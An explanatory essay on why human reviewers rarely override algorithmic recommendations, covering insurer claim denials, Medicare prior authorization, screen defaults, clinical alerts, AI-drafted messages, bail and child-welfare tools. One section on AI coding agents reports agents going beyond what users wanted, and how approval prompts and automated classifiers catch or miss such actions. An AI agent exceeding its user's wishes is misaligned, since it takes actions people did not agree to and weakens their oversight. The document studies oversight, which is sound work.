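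The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when a job has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, stronger rewards for that task draw effort away from the other. If a school pays teachers for test scores, for instance, they may teach less of what the tests leave out.

A simple version of their model shows why. A reviewer puts effort s into speed and q into care. The employer pays α for each unit of s. It can't measure care, but the reviewer values each unit of it at v, out of professional pride or concern for the people affected. Effort costs the reviewer ½s² + ½q² + gsq, where g is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much harder it is to be careful when working fast. The reviewer does best by choosing

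s = (α − gv) / (1 − g²) and q = (v − gα) / (1 − g²)

as long as neither is negative. Since α has a minus sign in the formula for q, a higher reward for speed means less care. With v = 10 and g = 0.5:

| Reward for speed (α) | Effort on speed | Effort on care |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The reviewer in the last row cares about the work as much as the reviewer in the first row. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage if the unmeasured task is essential and people will do some work without a bonus.

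They also suggested giving the two kinds of task to different people. In the time example, reviewers could pass doubtful cases to a colleague who has no quota. If passing on a case takes 3 minutes, a reviewer with a quota of 200 has time to pass on 80 a day, far more than the 20 in dispute. But those 20 cases would take the colleague 400 minutes a day, so the organization would have to pay most of another salary. A throughput target can hide this expense by leading reviewers to skip the careful work.

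### Experiments on time pressure

Time pressure may also change how people judge advice. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they replaced a correct answer with the software's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the errors larger, because the experts moved further toward the bad advice.

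In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with AI help. Time pressure changed which forms of help were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used that help differently from the others. Neither experiment supports the claim that people under pressure accept everything the AI suggests.

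In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who expected to justify something narrower, such as their response time, did not show the same improvement. This fits the multitask model, although the students had no job to lose and the researchers could measure accuracy exactly, which many employers can't.

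### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain tests and treatments after patients have had them. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those that justify the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director, who signs the denial.

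In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

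Slower reviews would have cost more than they saved. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and it estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. But former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and a doctor process a denial, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna added the test. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or full-time work for about 60 doctors over those two months.

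Cigna calls the reporting inaccurate. In its undated rebuttal, the company says that:

- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically;
- doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and most patients pay nothing extra;
- the software matches codes and involves no algorithm or AI;
- the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

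Cigna also maintains that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 would take one minute.

The result of Cigna's code matching is a recommendation in the sense used here, whether or not Cigna calls the process an algorithm. The 94% doesn't describe the doctors' decisions, because doctors see only the claims that fail the match. Their override rate would be the share of those claims they approved, which neither Cigna nor ProPublica has reported.

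Wrong PxDx denials can be hard to reverse, which weakens the best argument for the system, that a doctor adds little to a check this simple and mistakes are easy to fix. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previous record of one. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

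If the former employees are right, removing the pressure to work quickly would not have been enough to make these reviews meaningful, because doctors who see only a mismatch between two codes have little basis for disagreeing with the algorithm.

### A doctor who missed her numbers

Throughput targets had a clearer effect elsewhere at Cigna, where medical directors decided whether to follow nurses' recommendations to deny coverage. Those recommendations came from people rather than software, but here too, doctors could accept a recommendation faster than they could override it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is about Debby Day, who did this work for more than 15 years.

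Day said that nurses' files increasingly contained errors. One nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. Finding such mistakes took time. It was quicker to paste in the denial the nurse had drafted, a practice that Day and another former medical director said colleagues called "click and close".

Cigna's monthly dashboard gave each type of case a "handle time", such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. It also gave each doctor a score. Cigna would not explain the score, but Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that reproduced it exactly for 87% of the doctors:

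score = (cases handled × handle time) / time worked

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job. For someone who handled only four-minute cases, a score of 70% would require 84 cases in a 480-minute day. If each acceptance took the full four minutes and each override took 20, there would be time for nine overrides at 70% and none at 100%.

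Day repeatedly asked how Cigna measured quality. She said she and others also asked how often appeals reversed the doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them. Her supervisor told her on a recorded call that "nobody's asking you not to do quality work", but that they had to raise her productivity. She did not change her approach and retired in 2022.

Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said the journalists' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, though managers might speak to a doctor whose figure was far from the norm. It also denied tying pay to handle times, but Day's supervisor had written in a 2019 email that transaction volume was one of the factors in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

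Cigna's strongest reply was that a speed target would favor approvals, because a denial requires a closer look at the records and a letter to the patient. That depends on how much of the work the nurse has already done. A speed target favors the quicker decision, and Day and the other former director said denials were quicker when the wording was ready to paste. Cigna could settle this by publishing how long its doctors spent on each kind of decision. It also has a legitimate reason to care about speed, since patients may be waiting for treatment while a doctor checks the file.

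### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its use of PxDx met this requirement because doctors issued the denials. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

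At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He also found that PxDx had never processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and dismissed their challenges to it. The other three could still sue Cigna for breaching its duties to plan members, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair-competition law.

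Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026), which lawyers for both sides filed on August 24. The lawyers proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status by October 29, 2026, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The trial date was November 30, 2027.

### Medicare's WISeR model

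Since January 1, 2026, patients with traditional Medicare in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under a federal pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies review the requests and may use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes two safeguards: a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

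The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. The American Hospital Association put that share at 10–20%, according to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, and called it a "perverse incentive". If the share is 15% and a procedure costs Medicare $2,000, the company earns $300 from a denial that stands and nothing from an approval. Even if a fifth of such denials were later overturned, the company would still earn an average of $240 per denial. When a clinician overrides a recommendation to deny, the company gives up that money.

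CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adjusts the payments for accuracy and timeliness. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests this adjustment will help only as far as CMS can measure accuracy well. If a wrongly denied patient never appeals or resubmits the request, the denial may look like a genuine saving.

CMS pays the company, not the clinician, so the incentive affects the reviewer only if the company passes it on through quotas, bonuses or understaffing. The rule that a clinician must review denials could even create the opposite incentive, because a company with a backlog can save clinicians' time by approving requests.

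Hanson reports that between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies with concerns about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that an earlier batch of records showed widespread delays and denials and included reports of patient harm.

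Denial rates can't show whether clinicians agreed with the recommendations or gave in to pressure, and the same problem arises with the Polish profiles. CMS could start by publishing how often clinicians approved requests that the software had favored denying.

### Scoring staff on how much they use AI

Some employers now reward the use of AI itself. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Microsoft and Meta have also told employees that their use of AI would count in evaluations.

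How a target affects overrides depends on what the employer counts. If it counts how often people open a tool, a programmer who requests ten suggestions and rejects nine scores as well as one who accepts all ten. The careful programmer loses only the time spent checking. If the employer counts accepted suggestions, or the share of code that AI wrote, every rejection lowers the score. Programmers could protect their scores by accepting suggestions and rewriting them afterwards, but the company's records would then show that they agreed with suggestions they had replaced.

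Shopify, Microsoft and Meta have not published data showing whether their policies make staff less willing to reject AI output. Usage figures can't show this, because they would rise whether staff found the tools more helpful or had stopped questioning their output. To find out, a company would have to compare how many of the AI's errors its staff caught before and after it introduced the target.

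## Screens that make accepting easier than rejecting

The layout of a screen can discourage overrides even if a reviewer has plenty of time. Software designers decide which answer is already selected, how many clicks each choice takes and what happens if nobody responds. Six common designs favor acceptance:

| Design | To accept | To override |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected answer | Leave the selection alone | Change it |
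| Unequal clicks | Press one button | Open a menu, tick boxes, confirm |
| Batch approval | Approve the whole list | Find the case in the list and take it out |
| Silence counted as consent | Do nothing | Notice the case and object before the deadline |
| Drafted text | Send the draft | Rewrite it |
| Block that only a colleague can lift | Give up the original plan | Persuade the colleague |

Batch approval, which Cigna's doctors allegedly used, makes errors easy to miss because a single click covers many cases. If 4% of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 50 contains two errors on average, and 87% of batches contain at least one. A careful reviewer would therefore rarely approve a whole batch unchanged.

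Counting a lack of response as acceptance makes the records harder to interpret. If a work schedule takes effect at 5 p.m. unless a manager changes it, the database will show the same acceptance whether the manager checked the schedule, forgot about it or was on vacation.

### Why defaults affect decisions

People often stay with a default even when changing it is easy. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, and each affects a different part of the model of overriding described earlier:

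- *Effort.* Changing the default takes time or thought, which raises the fixed cost c.
- *Implied advice.* People assume that whoever set the default had a good reason, so they become less confident that it is wrong. This lowers p.
- *Loss aversion.* People weigh losses relative to the default more heavily than gains, which works like Δ, the extra loss from a mistaken override.

Implied advice therefore lowers the disagreement rate itself, while effort and loss aversion only keep reviewers from acting on their disagreements.

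Researchers can test whether effort explains a default's effect by making the default as easy to change as to keep. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) came close to this in an online experiment on organ donation. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Changing the answer took one click, so physical effort can't explain much of the 40-point difference between opting in and opting out, although people may have wanted to avoid thinking about an unpleasant subject.

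Researchers can test for implied advice by telling people that a computer picked the default at random. If the default then has less effect, people had been treating it as a suggestion. Loss aversion is harder to isolate. Isaac Dinner and colleagues (2011) asked people to choose between two kinds of light bulb and list their thoughts as they decided. People tended to think first of reasons to keep the default. When they were asked to consider the alternative first, the default lost most of its effect.

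Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found larger effects where people saw the default as advice or as the status quo. But many of these studies involved a single choice. Effort probably matters more to a reviewer who makes the same choice 200 times a day, because an extra ten seconds per override adds up over a shift.

### Defaults in clinical orders

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Justin Bekelman and Mitesh Patel, tested a default order in radiotherapy meant to relieve symptoms of advanced cancer. Daily imaging to position the patient is usually unnecessary for this treatment, so the default was no daily imaging, which doctors could change. The researchers introduced it at five practices at randomly chosen times. Daily imaging fell from 68% of treatment courses to 32%. After allowing for changes over time and differences between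 patients, the researchers attributed about 19 percentage points of the fall to the default.

Patel and colleagues (2016) reported an even larger change in prescriptions. The university's health system set its software to order the generic version of a drug unless the prescriber ticked a box asking for the brand. Generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, but few other causes could produce such a sudden jump.

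Ticking a box takes about a second, so most of the prescribers who had been ordering brand-name drugs probably had no strong preference for them. The default changed their prescriptions without suppressing much disagreement. The same effect would be more worrying for decisions that reviewers cared about.

In both cases, the designers wanted to change what doctors ordered and had good reasons. A designer may instead preselect the most common answer just to save staff time. The effect on overrides can be the same, so an organization has to check what happens to patients for whom the default is wrong, whatever the designer intended.

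### A drug alert that doctors could not dismiss alone

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger design at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. They wanted to stop clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians often dismiss ordinary drug alerts. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes the new alert as a "nearly hard stop" because prescribers had to call the pharmacy to go ahead.

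The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice. Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the new-alert group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the standard-practice group. But four patients in the new-alert group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months, although Penn Medicine said the delays had not harmed any of the four.

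If clinicians with the new alert had responded like the others, they would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The block stopped about 85 additional orders, or 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Assuming a dangerous delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the block would do more good than harm only if at least 1 in 21 of those orders would have caused such a bleed. The trial did not measure this. Its main outcome was whether the clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes, so an abandoned order counted as a success even if the patient needed both drugs.

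Some blocks may be justified despite the delays. A block is less dangerous when a pharmacist can answer at once and has the authority to approve an exception. If the pharmacist is busy or reluctant, the patient has to wait even though the prescriber may have been right.

### AI-drafted messages

A reviewer can disagree with one sentence in a draft and still send the draft. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others, and for the rest told the AI how to revise its draft. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

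| | Writing from scratch | Editing a draft | Telling the AI what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

These averages imply that doctors in the editing group spent about 21 seconds on a draft they left unchanged. Changing a draft took 29 seconds longer, which made it about as slow as writing a new answer. One doctor would have advised waiting two weeks before hair washing, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

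Doctors changed more drafts when they had to instruct the AI, even though this took longer, perhaps because they found giving instructions less tiring than editing. On average, raters found the AI-assisted answers more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those the doctors wrote alone. A doctor who leaves in advice that differs from their own may also be doing what the hospital wants. Another participant pointed out that a hospital would prefer all its surgeons to give patients the same date for a follow-up visit.

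Evidence from actual patient messages is harder to interpret. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used software to look for errors in 1,570 AI drafts at Stanford Health Care. The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained 36 flagged errors, or 0.27 per draft, compared with 0.69 per draft in those they didn't use, so clinicians seem to have avoided many of the bad ones. They were good at spotting obvious faults, such as a wrong name, but the drafts they used had slightly higher rates of some subtle omissions than the unused drafts, such as not telling a patient that they needed more urgent care.

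Those differences were about one percentage point or less, which could be chance in a sample of 132. The software also missed errors. A physician who checked 100 drafts found problems in 57, while the software found problems in 36. The software examined drafts rather than final messages, so clinicians may have corrected some of those 36 before sending them.

Other studies looked at what remained after editing. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident physicians edited summaries of patients' hospital stays, making over 20% fewer edits to AI drafts than to summaries by physicians. Senior physicians judged the edited versions equal in overall quality, but found slightly more false details, most of them minor, in those that had started as AI drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*,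 an audit of 50 drafts found an invented detail in one, which recorded procedures that had not taken place. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the detail, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

Clinicians also ignore many drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three early deployments in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a figure of 19.4% at a New York health system. A draft is a weak default if the clinician can easily start with a blank page, but it may have more influence once the clinician decides to use it. At one hospital, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its wording, according to *AI-generated draft replies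 to patient messages*.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Until recently, they often asked the user to approve commands one at a time. Each command is a recommendation that the user reviews before it runs. Users mostly say yes, so this default is less cautious than it looks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026) reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

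Careful users can also have a high approval rate. If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. Clinicians, too, can have good reasons for approving almost everything. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors accepted an AI system's messages to patients, with or without edits, in 93.3% of simulated cases. Their edits to the system's clinical notes did not significantly improve the quality of care.

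An organization can test whether reviewers would notice a bad recommendation by planting one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. A classifier, a model that decides whether to block a command, stopped 89% of the same commands.

The testers knew they were taking part in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, although testers who clicked through quickly would also have reached 50 prompts sooner.

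Users reject an agent's plans much more often than its commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users turned down 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. That rate and the 3% for commands don't measure the same kind of disagreement, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for changes. But the contrast shows that users do not approve everything out of habit.

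On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews commands. If it blocks one, the agent looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. OpenAI had released a similar option for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an example from inside OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have required a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. In four of the seven, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three reached the user.

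That reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a larger share than Anthropic's users approved, yet it caught 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. The approval rate alone is therefore a very poor measure of how well a reviewer detects danger.

Replacing the prompts also means that a command goes ahead unless the software stops it, and the user may never see it. Users will reject fewer commands for this reason alone, even if the new system is safer. Anthropic wanted both safety and speed. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that the company's agent now works nine times longer between interruptions.

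The change's effect on safety depends on how carefully the user reviewed commands before. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that users who had carefully checked every command might be worse off, and advised against replacing careful review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

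### Making people think before they accept

A designer can also make accepting the algorithm's decision take more work. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick, automatic decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

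A common design has people enter their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with and are less likely to adopt its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that illustrates the problem. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

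*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three screen designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. People had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. However, people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

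Answering first can also make people too attached to their own view. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. An organization that measured success by the number of overrides would count even overrides of correct advice as an improvement.

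The eye doctors took 52 seconds to write an answer and 28 to review a draft and edit it where necessary. If they had to write their own answer before seeing each draft, each message could take about 80 seconds, and the draft would no longer save any time. Asking for this in a random tenth of cases would add only about five seconds per message on average, and would also give the hospital a sample of the doctors' independent judgments. But it would do little to prevent errors in the other nine-tenths.

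Too much friction can lead people to avoid review altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found that some OpenAI staff had told Codex to run every command beginning with "python" without asking, which let the agent do almost anything. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Those users had accepted every command in advance, so they would not have seen an extra step in the approval prompt.

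## Blame, supervision and the fear of standing out

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and a well-designed screen may accept a recommendation they think is wrong because they are afraid of blame. The argument goes like this:

1. An override is the reviewer's own decision, so people blame the reviewer if it turns out badly.
2. If an accepted recommendation turns out badly, the reviewer can put some of the blame on the software or on whoever chose it.
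3. Reviewers foresee this difference and care about it.
4. They therefore accept some recommendations they believe to be wrong, even if no rule tells them to.

Staff can fear standing out even without a formal procedure for overrides, but a procedure can add to the fear, as it did for Polish counselors who knew the ministry could read their justifications.

Blame depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Everyone can see the error when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Fear of blame should therefore discourage judges from overriding recommendations to detain much more than recommendations to release, yet in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges overrode recommendations to detain far more often. Fear may have kept them from overriding even more of these, but they still rejected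 over half.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested whether a recommendation reduces the consequences judges face for mistakes. From March 2011, court staff in Kentucky used a checklist to score defendants from 0 to 24 on their risk of missing court or committing a new offense. They could tell the judge, in a phone call of a few minutes, whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). That June, a law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law did not change the scoring and included no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

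Judges could already ask for the risk level, so this recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk. If recommendations also protect judges from blame, more defendants should have avoided money bail. Suppose that money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge counts jailing someone as a loss of 10 and being blamed for a defendant's misconduct after a lenient decision as a loss of 50. The judge will require money bail when the risk of misconduct is above 10%, because at 10% both choices have an expected loss of 5. If the recommendation halves the blame, the cutoff rises to 20%.

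In about 131,000 cases, the share of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of this increase could have come from judges considering risk levels they had previously ignored, because the law also required them to do so. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation alone added 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, where the baseline was 16%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, although judges learned nothing new about them from a "low risk" label.

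The recommendation therefore did more than inform judges, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or preferred the option that needed no explanation, although they could override the recommendation with a few words such as "flight risk". McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame "may go to the legislature".

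Later evidence suggests that any protection had limited effects. According to a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Stevenson's finding that Kentucky judges drifted back to their old habits also counts against the blame argument, because they could still cite the law.

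Kentucky's experience provides little evidence about blame for overrides, because a judge who rejected the recommendation there imposed money bail, and nobody could easily show that this was a mistake.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Malpractice cases provide a more direct test. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others learned what an AI system had found in the same scan. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells such systems, gives the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable:

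| Missed condition | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Jurors were clearly harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the problem without any AI. But at least half of the jurors blamed the radiologist even when the AI had made the same mistake, and the podcast Code & Cure describes the protection from agreeing with the AI as slight. The evidence from this experiment is therefore stronger for added blame after disagreeing with the AI than for protection after agreeing with it.

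The results apply to missed diagnoses. Jurors might judge a radiologist differently for sending a patient for an unnecessary biopsy, whether the radiologist followed a false alarm from the AI or overrode the AI to report a problem.

When jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share blaming the radiologist for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that publishes its software's error rates could therefore make reasonable overrides easier to defend.

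Mock jurors were also less inclined to hold a radiologist liable for a missed problem if the radiologist had interpreted the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only after the AI had flagged it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes this 2026 experiment, which involved nearly 300 mock jurors. AJMC (2026) cautions that the experiment can't predict the outcomes of real cases, and that reading twice may not help if the AI misses the problem.

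None of these experiments tested whether radiologists change their decisions out of fear. Evidence from other professions is mixed. Albright cites a finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. But The People Lab's *What factors predict social workers' decision-making in child welfare?*, based on ten years of investigations in a mid-sized city, found that investigators' decisions stayed stable after bad outcomes. More experienced investigators were also more likely to override the agency's decision tools in favor of less intervention, the direction in which a mistake is most likely to make the news.

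### The moral crumple zone

Following an algorithm's decision may do little to protect staff from blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

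One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on them, even though they had acted on the information they were given. Another example, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, is less relevant to accepting recommendations, because the autopilot had switched itself off and the pilots were flying the plane themselves when they lost control.

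If reviewers expect blame for wrong acceptances as well as wrong overrides, they have less reason to defer. In the earlier model, let bₒ be the blame for a wrong override and bₐ the blame for a wrong acceptance. The reviewer then overrides when

p > (L + bₒ) / (B + L + bₒ + bₐ)

With B and L both equal to 10, the threshold changes as follows:

| Blame for a wrong override | Blame for a wrong acceptance | Reviewer overrides when p is above |
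|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.50 |

The ratio of blame in the third row is roughly the same as in the jurors' verdicts on the brain bleed. A reviewer in that position would still make the 60 overrides at p = 0.6 in the worked example, but not if all the blame for wrong acceptances fell on the software. The crumple zone therefore weakens the pressure to accept without removing it. But heavy blame for both errors is a poor solution, because it punishes people for mistakes they may have been unable to avoid.

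### Child-neglect reports in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Call screeners take reports about children and recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so the tool affects only the others, most of which concern neglect. The tool uses county records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates.

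*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes two special rules. If the score is 18 or higher and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen displays a "High Risk Protocol" message and the default is to investigate. Staff then need a supervisor's explicit approval to close the report without an investigation. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the software recommends no investigation, but staff can investigate without special approval. The county has made overriding harder only when it would leave a high-risk child without a visit. This makes sense if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation, but it means unnecessary investigations get less scrutiny.

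For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. To override the high-risk default, staff had to write an explanation, which the designers had intended to prompt reflection. Staff found writing these explanations tedious and doubted that anyone used their comments to improve the tool. Some had received replies that only explained why the score was right.

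Staff knew that at monthly meetings an analytics team discussed how often they overrode the default. They did not know whether there was an acceptable rate, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff admitted going along with scores they disagreed with. An uncertain limit may discourage more overrides than a published one, because staff who don't know the limit may stay well below it.

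The pressure also applied to scores below the cutoff for the default. One screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her switch from no investigation to an investigation after seeing a score that was high but not high enough to trigger the default. She said, "I have to recommend it". Several of her colleagues also said the score never changed their decisions, but this episode is a reason to treat such statements with caution.

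Staff also faced pressure in the opposite direction. Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations but can't see the scores, complained about cases that supervisors had sent them against their own judgment. One supervisor decided against investigating a family with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. A reviewer who wants to avoid standing out may therefore have to annoy either the analytics team or colleagues.

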